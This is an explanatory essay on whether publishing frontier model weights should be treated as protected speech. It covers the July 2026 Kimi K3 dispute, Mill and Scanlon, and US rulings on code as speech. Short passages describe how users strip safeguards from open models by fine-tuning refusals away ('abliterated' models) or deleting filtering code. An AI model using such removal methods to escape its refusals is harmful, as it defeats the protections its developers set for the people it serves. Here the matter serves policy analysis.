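# Free speech, liability and the open release of frontier AI model weights

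## What open-weight release is and who disputes it

Open-weight release is the publication of an AI model's weights, so that anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The developer runs text through a program with billions of adjustable numbers and corrects them little by little until the output becomes useful. Nearly everything the finished model can do depends on these numbers, so anyone who has them and a short program to run them has the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service the developer controls. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and the main models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are closed.

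The dispute concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. Some people defend publishing a model's weights as they would defend publishing a book. They think the state should allow publication and punish anyone who later uses the weights to do a specific harm. Others answer that weights work more like tools than texts, that nobody can undo a release, and that penalties come too late for the worst harms. Americans have made the speech argument most forcefully, because the First Amendment gives speech unusually strong protection against the government.

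### What a downloader gains and a developer gives up

The most obvious benefit is that anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without asking anyone's permission. The largest models, however, are too big for a laptop, so their users must buy or rent a data-centre server. *Kimi K3*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's description of the model it released in July 2026, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer Willison (2026) noted that the files came to 1.56 terabytes when they appeared on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Renting is fairly easy. When Willison wrote, OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, already listed seven providers of K3, most of them charging the same price as Moonshot. Smaller open models can run on a home computer, so their users need not send private data to another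 company.

Anyone who downloads the model can also inspect it. Outside researchers can test it for flaws without a provider watching or limiting them. Attackers can do the same, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that weaknesses found in an open model may carry over to similar closed ones.

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model. It usually costs far less than the original training, and it changes what the model does or refuses to do. People fine-tune open models to handle minority languages, draft legal documents or take medical notes. Users can also remove the safeguards that developers use to keep a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring. They can fine-tune the refusals away or delete the filtering code that came with the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable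 to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which describes a model stripped of its refusals. That figure counts search results and doesn't measure how capable the models are. According to Bengio and colleagues, taking harmful material out of the training data can resist malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. They also judge that nobody yet knows how well such methods stand up to real attackers.

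Lastly, the downloader can copy the files and pass them on. Most of what the developer gives up follows from this. CBS News reports that when Anthropic found customers using Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. The developer of an open model cannot see such use on other people's hardware and has no account to close. It can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make people install it, and it cannot recall the original. Hosting sites can take the files down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual wrongdoers, but a determined person will find a copy saved or posted elsewhere.

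A closed model can go offline overnight. In the summer of 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, after a disagreement with the White House over a security flaw, described in Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). No order could now do the same to K3, but the power to recall a closed model is also a risk for its customers. The Next Web reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI launched GLM-5.2 one day after Fable 5 went offline and cited the shutdown as evidence that nobody can rely on American models.

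Closed weights can be stolen. A theft would resemble an open release of a more capable model, but no developer would have prepared for it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, though they doubt that current security would stop the best-equipped attackers.

### Degrees of openness

Irene Solaiman's paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gave the field its usual way of describing how open a model is, a scale of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a later scale of seven steps. At the first step, outsiders cannot use the model at all. At the second, they can use it through one application, such as a chatbot. At the third, they can use it through code that sends requests to the developer's servers, and at the fourth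 they can also fine-tune it there. At the fifth, they can download the weights. The last two steps add the training data and code, first with restrictions on use and then without. The newer scale omits staged release, which is better understood as a way of moving along the scale, widening access step by step and looking for harm in between.

Journalists and politicians often call all downloadable models "open source", which is wrong for most of them. Open-source software comes with the material needed to change it and a licence that places few conditions on the user. Meta's Llama models come without their training data, so outsiders can adjust the existing weights but cannot retrain the model to produce new ones, as a Lawfare analysis of Llama 3.2 explains. K3's licence is too restrictive to qualify, because a business that rents out models and earns more than $20 million in revenue over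 twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. CBS News describes Kimi as both open-weight and open-source, but Moonshot calls it only open-weight, as Willison notes with approval.

The fifth step matters far more to the argument about danger than the two above it, because once people can download the weights, the developer can no longer monitor use, refuse requests, or patch or recall the model. Adding data, code and a generous licence makes the model more useful to honest builders and scholars, but criminals will ignore the licence.

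### The quarrel of July 2026

Moonshot launched K3 as a service on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 came close to the best closed models, but government testers in Britain and the United States found it significantly worse at hacking than those models. It was also much cheaper. Within days, demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company stopped taking new subscriptions. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) concludes from this that weights are not a complete product without the capacity to serve them.

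The launch revived an older plan in Washington. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have cut off access for Americans without a licence. Officials who feared for innovation blocked that proposal and several like it, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), but some of them had since left. Within a week of the launch, the administration had settled on a narrower position. It praised open weights in general but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatening sanctions and Entity List designations for distillation that amounts to theft. Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026)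 reported that Beijing was apparently weighing export limits on its own open models at the same time. By November, US officials had still not restricted the Chinese models and were discussing whether to make American companies disclose their use of them, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. They argue that open weights let small firms and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, preserve competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or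 reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that flaws are found faster when more people can look for them, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions.

Google and OpenAI did not sign the letter at first, but added their names over the following weekend. OpenAI's position was awkward because two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as jointly warning policymakers about powerful open models. A later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 organisations, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

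Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. He writes that the company has never advocated a ban on open weights, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for conquest or repression. Open release is irrelevant to that fear, since the worst such model might be kept secret within an army. His second fear is that models will be used in cyberattacks or biological attacks, or will not behave as their makers intend. He thinks open weights may carry more of this second kind of risk than closed ones, because developers can hardly apply guardrails to them or monitor them and cannot withdraw them. But he sees no use in forbidding American businesses to run Chinese models, since the people he worries about are unlikely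 to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei instead asks for tighter control of advanced chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He agrees with the signatories about access, competition and customer control. But he disputes that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years.

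Critics doubted Anthropic's denial that it wants to ban open-weight models. In the full headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) charges that the company wants to ban everything that makes them good. Masnick regards distillation as a form of learning, considers the theft accusation hypocritical from companies that trained on whatever they could get, and doubts that Moonshot had time to distil a model as new as Fable 5. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, had already accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competition. A milder critic, the law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds the cybersecurity concerns credible but expects restrictions to favour large companies and still leave sophisticated attackers with access.

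The charge that Anthropic wants a ban is hard to reconcile with a post that argues against one. The testing proposal deserves more scrutiny. Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that a model's access to the market could depend on passing, in which case failing would amount to a ban on that model. Such a rule would also affect open and closed developers unequally. Testers should allow for fine-tuning, which means treating an open model's removable safeguards as if they were absent, so an open model could fail where an equally capable closed one passes. That may be the right result, but a test that is neutral on paper could in practice block some publications in advance.

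All the parties have money at stake, so motive does little to settle who is right. Moonshot sells subscriptions and paid access to K3, and its licence requires large hosting businesses to reach an agreement with it. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers for the same purpose. Hugging Face's business depends on developers having models to share. Many of the smaller signatories build products on open models and would pay more without them. Google and OpenAI make their money from closed models but also offer open ones. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in May and preparing to go public, offers only closed models and would gain from weaker open competition. Amodei acknowledges that it would gain from a ban.

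### The argument in four premises

The signatories of the July letter argue from competition, customer control and security, and never mention free speech. The case for treating release as publication comes mostly from lawyers and policy institutes. No party to the dispute states it in full, so the version below combines their arguments.

1. Publishing weights is like publishing speech.
2. The state should not stop speech in advance because some people will misuse it.
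3. Penalties for specific harms deal adequately with misuse.
4. Release adds little to what attackers already have.

Therefore the state should leave open-weight release free, and punish those who do harm with the models.

Lawyers disagree about the first premise. The Abundance Institute, in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024), told the American government that the First Amendment limits its power over the publication of open models, and one Lawfare essay calls language models "pure speech". Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replies that weights function mainly as instructions for machines, unlike source code, which programmers also use to express ideas to each other. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and would build speech protections into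 any licensing scheme regardless. The third premise is close to the July signatories' request for protections tied to demonstrated harms. The fourth is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that already posed by other models, the internet and other tools. It can be true of one release but not the next, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

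The other three premises can hold even if the first is false. If weights are tools and not speech, the second premise is still true of books and newspapers but no longer applies to weights. The third and fourth still make a respectable case for free release, like the case for any useful product whose misuse the law can handle. But the defender loses the strong presumption against restricting speech, so the state would need only an ordinary reason to restrict release.

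The fourth premise can also be false while the others are true. A release might help attackers a great deal and still be speech, and penalties might still deter most of them. The argument would then depend more on the third premise. If the fourth premise is true, a weak third premise matters less, because there is little extra harm for penalties to prevent.

The second premise depends partly on the third. People tolerate dangerous speech partly because the law can act afterwards against whoever does the damage. This is reasonable for fraud or harassment, but it may not be for an engineered epidemic, since the culprit could be dead or beyond reach and no court could compensate the victims. If the third premise fails for harms of that size, the second is weaker for those harms but not for others. A person could then accept that weights are speech and defend the release of nearly every model,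 while still wanting to block the release of the few that would help someone kill on that scale.

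## Why speech is protected, and whether the reasons reach model weights

The comparison between weights and books is first a moral argument and then a legal one. Speech can do serious harm, and liberal societies tolerate more harm from speech than from other conduct. The comparison holds only as far as their reasons for doing so also apply to a weights file. Justice Everywhere's *Intellectually Humble Free Speech Law* gives the three reasons philosophers usually cite: free speech helps people find the truth, democracy needs it, and it is part of personal autonomy. Many defenders of free speech also distrust the officials who would censor it. That distrust applies to weights better than the other reasons do, because it doesn't depend on whether a model expresses anything.

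### Mill on opinions and poisons

The classic treatment is *On Liberty* (1859), in which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. This harm principle does not by itself protect speech, because speech affects other people. *On the Relation Between Chapters One and Two*, an essay on Mill's book, lists damaged reputations, mental anguish and persuasion to commit antisocial acts among the effects of communication. Riley (2005), in *J. S. Mill's doctrine of freedom of expression*, takes Mill to have treated speech much as he treated trade: society has the authority to regulate both, but usually does better to leave them alone unless the damage is severe. On that reading, free speech is a policy justified by its good results, and anyone who wants to extend it to model weights must show that the results would be good there too.

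In Mill's best-known exception to free speech, a newspaper may print the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, but a speaker who says the same thing to an excited mob outside a corn-dealer's house may deserve punishment, and so may someone who hands round a placard there, because in those circumstances the opinion instigates violence. A developer who posts weights on a public site is closer to the newspaper, since it addresses nobody in particular and urges nobody to do anything. But the example is of limited use because it concerns instigation, and the main danger from weights is that they could help someone who has already decided to do harm, such as attacking a hospital's computers.

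A passage on poisons in the last chapter of *On Liberty* comes closer. If people used poison only for murder, Mill writes, the state would be right to prohibit its sale. But people also need it for innocent purposes, and a ban would stop them as well. He therefore proposes that sellers label the poison and record the buyer's name and address, the time of sale, the quantity and the stated purpose. These measures would hardly hinder honest buyers but would make it hard for a murderer to escape detection. Mill rejects requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would always add expense and would sometimes make the poison impossible to get for legitimate uses.

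This compromise suits closed models quite well, since the provider can record what each customer asks for, but it does not suit open weights. A hosting site could register the first downloaders, but any of them can pass a perfect copy to someone who isn't registered, and unlike a bottle of poison, the file never runs out. A follower of Mill who accepts the comparison with poison must therefore either allow the release without a reliable register or prevent it, and Mill does not discuss a poison that buyers can copy.

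### Truth and self-government

Mill gives four grounds for free discussion. A silenced opinion may be true. If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth. Even a wholly true doctrine becomes a prejudice when nobody contests it, and in time the people who hold it may forget what it means.

A weights file is an odd candidate for free speech protection because it does not state an opinion. In Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023), Zuzanna Warso argues that models encode patterns and knowledge from their training data and so "encapsulate and communicate ideas". In *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025), by contrast, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison argue that a general-purpose model has no intention to communicate, so its output is not speech and its users have at most a weak right to receive it. They add that protecting the output would not serve the marketplace of ideas,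 self-government or self-expression.

As a moral argument, this draws a conclusion about users too quickly from a fact about the model. The model's lack of intention is a good reason to deny that it has a right to speak, but it has little bearing on what people lose when they cannot use a model. People learn from things that nobody meant as a message, such as a fossil or a thermometer, and a curious person has much the same interest in a correct answer whatever produced it.

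The search for truth therefore gives some support to open weights, because researchers who have them can examine how a model reaches its answers and check the developer's claims about it. But Mill's strongest point, that a censor who silences an opinion assumes his own infallibility, loses most of its force here. An official who stops a release because the model can help design a pathogen is not judging whether any opinion is true. He may be wrong about the danger, but so may anyone who regulates medicines or aircraft. Greater harms can also outweigh the benefits to inquiry. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"*, a set of philosophy of law course notes, makes this criticism of Mill in general, arguing that a defence based on the value of true beliefs gives way whenever something else, such as security, is worth more.

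The argument from self-government supports a similar claim. Citizens need facts and arguments that their government would rather they did not hear, and they can now use AI models to look for them. If officials decided which models the public could run, they could favour the ones that portrayed them well. Citizens therefore have a democratic interest in capable models that no government controls. That interest does not necessarily require the weights of the most capable model as soon as it is finished, since a voter can investigate a minister's record with last year's model. The democratic argument is much stronger against a total ban on open weights than against withholding a few releases.

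### Scanlon's nerve-gas recipe

The autonomy that justifies protecting speech can be the speaker's or the listener's. Some of the choices engineers make when they train a model express views, for instance about what the model should refuse to do. Atkinson and colleagues accept that protection becomes more plausible the more closely a developer directs what a model produces. But a ban on releasing the weights would not stop a developer from publishing its views in an essay.

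The philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a theory around the listener in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972). He held that a legal restriction on expression can never be justified, even in part, by the harm people suffer from coming to hold false beliefs, or by the harm that follows when expression merely persuades someone that a harmful act is worth doing. As MIT OpenCourseWare sets out his reasoning, a government is legitimate only if citizens can accept its authority while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Such citizens decide for themselves what to believe and which reasons to act on, so they could not also give the state the power to withhold reasons that might convince them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* describes this kind of theory as a side-constraint on the state, which differs from Mill's appeal to good results.

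Scanlon's principle rules out certain justifications for restricting expression rather than protecting a class of acts, so the state can have both a bad reason and a good reason for stopping the same publication. Under this principle, a government could not justify blocking a model's release on the grounds that the model might persuade people to refuse military service, but it could still cite the risk that the model could guide people through making a weapon.

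Scanlon gives the example of a misanthropic inventor who has found a simple way for anyone to make nerve gas in a kitchen. He thinks the law may forbid the inventor to hand out the recipe, just as it may forbid him to hand out cans of the gas. Either act would greatly increase most people's power to hurt each other, and it does not matter that one of them is an act of expression. Scanlon's principle protects expression that gives people reasons to act, but the recipe gives them the means to do something they may already want to do.

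The course notes question whether anyone can maintain the distinction between giving people reasons to act and giving them the means. Suppose an adviser tells a bank robber that a certain bank has lax security. This gives her both a reason to choose that bank and some of the means of robbing it. A model's answers often do both too, since it can argue, inform and instruct in one conversation. But the difficult cases are mostly those in which the information is slight or general, whereas detailed, working instructions for making a nerve agent count as means on any sensible reading.

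Scanlon would let the state stop both the recipe and the gas, so it hardly matters to him which one a model resembles more. It does matter to anyone who thinks recipes deserve more protection than he gave them, and the resemblance depends on the task. A model that plans a chemical synthesis and works out why a step failed is like a recipe, though it also helps the user follow it. Someone must still buy the materials and do the laboratory work without being poisoned. Hacking takes place largely on computers, so a model that can operate a computer can carry out the steps as well as describe them. For that task the model is close to the gas itself, though someone still has to run it and give it a goal.

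Scanlon later gave up the foundation of his theory. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) calls his appeal to autonomy a mistake because it is "implausibly broad". As a general rule, it would seem to stop the state from restricting false advertisements on the ground that customers might believe them. He now asks whether a proposed power of regulation would threaten people's interests in speaking, in hearing others, and in living in a society where their fellow citizens can do both. He still thinks the state may not censor political argument to save citizens from false beliefs, because citizens have an important interest in making up their own minds about politics and a government with that power would clearly threaten it.

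Godfrey-Smith's *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy* (2026) revives the argument that Scanlon abandoned. He distinguishes offering people reasons from interfering with them, typically through force, threats or the law. He mainly wants to defend speech that leaves listeners free to choose. A supporter of open release could use this distinction to argue that a developer who publishes weights interferes with nobody. Interference comes only later, when a user attacks someone, and the state can then act against that user. But Godfrey-Smith himself raises the objection that coercion is not the only kind of harm, and someone who hands out cans of nerve gas interferes with nobody either.

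Scanlon's later approach is more useful for weights. It focuses on the power to block releases and what a government might do with it, so it can be applied without first deciding whether a weights file is an expression of something.

### Distrust of the censor

Mill thought that the state could abuse its power to prevent crime far more easily than its power to punish it, because officials can fairly describe almost any freedom as helping some kind of criminal. He made this point in *On Liberty* about the sale of poisons, not about opinions, so it applies to weights even if they are only tools. *Freedom of Expression and the Liberalism of Fear* draws on the same pessimism in Mill to defend wide tolerance, even of false and hateful speech, and looks for other ways to deal with the resulting harms.

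People who distrust officials to regulate speech have at least as much reason to distrust them to regulate AI. A capable general model can help with nearly any task, including crimes, so an official could find grounds for stopping almost any release. The official's choices would also affect which companies prosper and what tools everyone else has.

The fear of concentrated control also applies to model weights. Book censorship leaves citizens with fewer ideas to consider. A government that decided who could run capable models, or a few companies that were their only suppliers, would control a means of doing research, writing, programming and much other work. An order like the one that took Fable and Mythos offline can't disable weights that people have already downloaded, which may be the best moral argument for releasing them.

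Officials sometimes abuse their power to license medicines and explosives, yet few people would abolish it. Distrust of officials supports narrow rules, published tests and a right of appeal to a court. It supports leaving every release unrestricted only if officials would do more harm with a narrow power to restrict releases than the worst releases would do without it. Open release also spreads power less evenly than its defenders sometimes suggest, because a very large model is most useful to people who can pay for the servers to run it.

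### How a model differs from a text

Nobody can undo a release of model weights, as critics often stress, but nobody can recall a book either once enough people have copies. Irreversibility makes a mistake more serious, but it does not separate weights from texts, and other differences between the two matter more.

A text can help someone commit a crime only if that person understands it, decides to act on it and has the skill to do so, and many would-be criminals fail or give up along the way. A model can take some of those steps itself. Warso argues in an essay for Open Future that harm still depends on the "substantial intent and effort" of whoever misuses the model. She compares release to publishing a book on how to set up a life-sciences laboratory, which people with the necessary expertise could then use to explore dangerous substances. She is right about intent, but a model that plans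 and carries out a task saves its user effort and can supply some of the expertise that her imagined reader already has. Her comparison therefore fits a chatbot better than an agent, which is a model that takes actions on a computer in pursuit of a goal.

A textbook also gives every reader the same page, whereas a model answers each user's particular question and helps again when an attempt fails. Teachers do this too, and free societies do not license conversations about chemistry. But a teacher can stop answering when a pupil's questions become alarming, while an open model will keep answering if someone has removed its refusals. The same adaptability accounts for much of a model's value to honest users, so it increases both the good and the harm that a release can do.

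Liberals often say that the remedy for bad speech is more speech, and Mill assumes in his case for discussion that opposing opinions will confront each other. But argument can't stop a computer worm or an epidemic. The July signatories reply that defenders can use equally capable models. This is plausible for software, where a repair can spread as easily as an attack, but less so for Amodei's example of a weaponised virus. How often defenders would succeed is an empirical question.

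Supporters of open release could also point out that more speech does not reliably remedy even bad speech. Justice Everywhere mentions data suggesting that falsehoods travel faster and farther than corrections, yet most liberals have not given up free speech. But deaths cannot be undone, while a society can often correct a false belief years later.

Finally, one release can serve any number of users. This is also true of a book, and text on the internet costs almost nothing to copy, but a copy of a model can do work. One person who can pay for the computers can have a thousand copies working at once, without the thousand readers that copies of a manual would need. Cost does limit the use of the largest models. A gang that rents servers also leaves records with the company that owns them, which serves a little of the purpose of Mill's register. Both constraints weaken as smaller models become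 more capable.

### A textbook, a lock-picking manual, a virus and an agent

Nearly every reason for protecting speech applies to a chemistry textbook. It explains why reactions happen, other chemists can dispute it, and a reader who wanted to make a poison would still have to do most of the work. Some poisoners have probably learned from such a book, but that is no reason to ban it.

A lock-picking manual is a harder case for Scanlon's early theory. Like the nerve-gas recipe, it supplies the means to do harm, so his principle does not protect it. The state may therefore weigh the manual's harms against its benefits, and here the benefits are greater. Locksmiths and hobbyists use it, a burglar can enter only one house at a time, and the police have a fair chance of catching him afterwards. The manual is a better comparison for supporters of open weights than the textbook, because they can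 admit that weights are tools and still argue that penalties for misuse are enough.

A programmer can read the source code of a computer virus to learn how the attack works, and someone who has never read the code can run it. American courts have dealt with these two uses of code in other cases. Researchers can often teach readers what they need to know with a fragment or a disabled version, which makes publishing a working copy harder to justify. On the other hand, an ordinary virus does only what its author wrote, and defenders who have a sample can often build a filter that recognises it.

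A human reader learns much less from the weights of a capable agent than from the virus code. Nobody learns to do anything by reading trillions of numbers, and researchers need other programs to study them. The agent may be more dangerous than the virus when it runs, because it can try another approach if a defence stops it. But a great many people have an honest use for an agent, while few have one for a working virus.

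An agent's abilities therefore matter more than its likeness to a text. An agent that is poor at hacking and biology may be no more dangerous than the chemistry textbook, but one that gave most of its users the power of Scanlon's inventor would be as hard to defend as the recipe, even if a court decided that its weights were speech.

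## Whether model weights count as speech in American law

In a free speech case, American courts first decide whether the First Amendment applies to the act at all (coverage). If it does, they then decide whether it bars the government's restriction (protection). A state can regulate the sale of chairs for any ordinary reason because the First Amendment does not cover it, but the state must justify a restriction on handing out leaflets, which is covered. Courts sometimes accept the justification, so a developer who persuades a court that the First Amendment covers model weights may still lose the case. A developer who fails to establish coverage would have to rely on the rights of the people who use the model, or on some other law.

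Judges discuss whether the First Amendment covers computer code because the same file can explain something to a programmer and make a machine do something. They rarely discuss this when the government restricts a book, since books are clearly covered. The leading cases on code concern encryption programs, a program for unlocking DVDs, and files for printing guns. None concerns model weights, so both sides have to argue by analogy.

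### Encryption and DVDs

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he developed an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Rozenshtein recounts that export rules required Bernstein to ask the State Department for permission to share it, and that the department refused permission for both the source code and an academic paper describing the algorithm. Source code is the text of a program as a programmer writes it. Other software must translate it into object code, the ones and zeros that control the machine, before a computer can run the program. Bernstein sued, and the trial court held that the paper and the source code were speech, and suggested that object code was too.

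In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him on narrower grounds. It held that the First Amendment covered encryption source code as cryptographers used it, because they wrote it for each other as well as for computers, much as mathematicians write equations. Reviewing these cases in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) notes that the majority relied on evidence that cryptographers actually used source code to state hypotheses precisely and to review each other's work. The majority expressed no opinion on object code, because the record contained nothing about its expressive uses. The dissenting judge regarded encryption source code as a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages, even if academics also shared it to show what they had built.

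The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the opinion, but the dispute ended before they ruled. According to Rozenshtein, the State Department settled and let Bernstein post both the paper and the code. The withdrawn opinion is not binding, although other courts still cite it. The lack of a binding precedent matters for AI because many of the largest American developers are in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

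Another professor, Peter Junger, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption source code he had written to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. They did not ask how Junger's readers would use his code, and said a court should consider what code can do later, when it decides whether the government may regulate it. They chose intermediate scrutiny, the milder of the two demanding tests for laws that burden speech, and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed.

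The defendant in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) had posted a program, in both source and object code, that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. A federal copyright statute forbids distributing such tools. The Second Circuit distinguished between the audiences a programmer might address. Giving commands to a computer is never speech in the constitutional sense. Communicating with the program's user sometimes is, but not if the user only has to click before the program does its job. Sharing code with another programmer is presumptively speech, and on Krause's reading, the court treated source code and object code alike here because a person can understand either. Although the First Amendment covered Corley's program, the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the restriction, since the statute applied to the program only because it could make a computer unlock a DVD.

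These decisions inspired the slogan "code is speech". Rozenshtein thinks they support only a much weaker claim, that something can be speech even though it is code. The decisions would also help a developer of AI models to different degrees. A court that followed *Bernstein* would want evidence that researchers express ideas to each other in weights. *Junger* requires less evidence, but it concerned source code, which a trained reader can follow, and no engineer can read trillions of weights as a musician reads a score. *Corley* is more promising because object code, like weights, is a mass of numbers, but the court included object code because some programmers can understand it.

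### The Third Circuit's five factors

The next important cases were about guns. In 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol made with a 3D printer, and the State Department ordered it to remove them. Von Sohsten recounts in *Is Code Protected Speech?* that the company sued, and that in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to let it post the files while the case continued. The court expressly left open whether the files were speech. The government settled in 2018, which set no precedent. According to a State Department spokesman, however, Justice Department lawyers had recommended the settlement because they thought they would probably lose the First Amendment argument.

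In the same year, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute digital instructions for printing a gun to anyone in the state who was not a registered or licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed and a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, challenged the law, arguing that all computer code is protected expression. On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, unanimously rejected that argument.

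Krause, who wrote the opinion, accepted that the First Amendment can cover code. But she held that a court cannot assume it does, because code is inherently functional. Anyone who claims coverage must show that the law burdens a particular use of the code that involves expressing or communicating ideas. The First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, meaning code with no expressive purpose, use or intent.

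She rejected the comparison with a musical score. Nobody has a purely functional use for a score, she wrote, because playing and composing music are always expressive, whereas code can make a machine carry out a task that expresses nothing. She added that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware are not unconstitutional just because programmers wrote the software. She thought code was closer to an aeronautical chart, which conveys information but which a pilot relies on as equipment. Another appeals court had likened such charts to a compass when it distinguished them from books.

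Krause listed five things that a court should consider:

1. The technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code.
2. How people use the code in context, including exactly how its writer or user interacts with it.
3. Who is communicating through the code and who is meant to receive the communication, such as another person or a machine.
4. The purpose of the code, which may be to perform a function, to express an idea, or both.
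5. What the code communicates, if anything.

She did not explain how much weight each factor carries or what a court should do when they conflict, and the court did not apply the factors to the gun files. In their complaint, the plaintiffs had listed types of file and asserted that all of them expressed technical, scientific, artistic and political matter. They had not explained which files New Jersey's law covered, how people used them, or what ideas they conveyed, and they had declined the trial court's offer to let them add such facts. The Third Circuit therefore upheld the dismissal without deciding whether the gun files were speech, or whether the law would survive if they were.

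Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) presents the decision as improving technology companies' chances of constitutional protection for their code, provided that judges find the code expressive enough. This is a fair description for a company that had no favourable precedent in its region. But the decision also means that an AI developer challenging a restriction in the Third Circuit could not simply call weights code and demand that the government justify the restriction. The developer would have to describe who uses the weights, how they use them, and what they express by doing so.

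### The petition to the Supreme Court

In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), case No. 26-184, Defense Distributed asks the Supreme Court to review the decision. Much of the petition concerns whether the case should have stayed in Texas. On free speech, the company argues that judges should consider the function of code only after finding that the First Amendment covers it, as the Sixth Circuit did in *Junger*. It points out that threats and incitement also have practical effects, but courts treat them as speech and then ask when the state may punish them. The company also complains that the five factors require plaintiffs to provide something like an expert's technical account before they have had a chance to gather evidence.

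The order in which courts consider coverage and function determines who has to prove what. If courts consider what the weights do only after deciding that the First Amendment covers them, the government must give evidence that a release is dangerous enough to restrict. If courts consider function first, the developer must start by showing that the release is expressive, and a government with a weak case might never have to defend it.

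Still, the comparison with threats is imperfect, because a threat does harm through the mind of the person who hears it, whereas a program can act without anyone understanding it. Defense Distributed cites a Second Circuit case that denied coverage to software designed to make users act without using their own judgement, so even a court on which the company relies has considered how software works before finding coverage. The company describes a broad consensus against the Third Circuit and quotes a 2022 remark by the D.C. Circuit that every appeals court to address the issue agreed that writing and sharing code is speech, but nobody had disputed coverage in the D.C. Circuit case. The clearest conflict is with *Junger*, whose reasoning Krause expressly rejected.

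The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey first waived its right to respond. The Court requested a response on 24 September, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. By 2 December the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case. It could decline, or agree to consider only where the case belongs. The plaintiffs' refusal to add facts is a practical reason to decline the speech question, because the justices would have to consider whether the First Amendment covers files that nobody has properly described to a court.

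A victory for the company would be of limited help to AI developers, because its petition concerns "communicative computer code" and a court would still have to decide whether weights communicate anything. Defense Distributed reports that, two weeks after the decision, a federal trial court in Florida called the Third Circuit's five-factor approach persuasive and denied temporary relief to other publishers of gun files because they had not supplied enough facts. The plaintiffs in that case sue the San Francisco City Attorney and the Attorney General of California in CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026).

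### Weights as instructions to a machine

Rozenshtein gives the most developed argument against treating weights as speech. He argues that code is speech only when people use it much as they use traditional forms of communication, so that its expressive role outweighs its functional one. He admits that this is a spectrum with no sharp line, but he thinks weights fall well on the non-speech side because they serve mainly as instructions to a machine.

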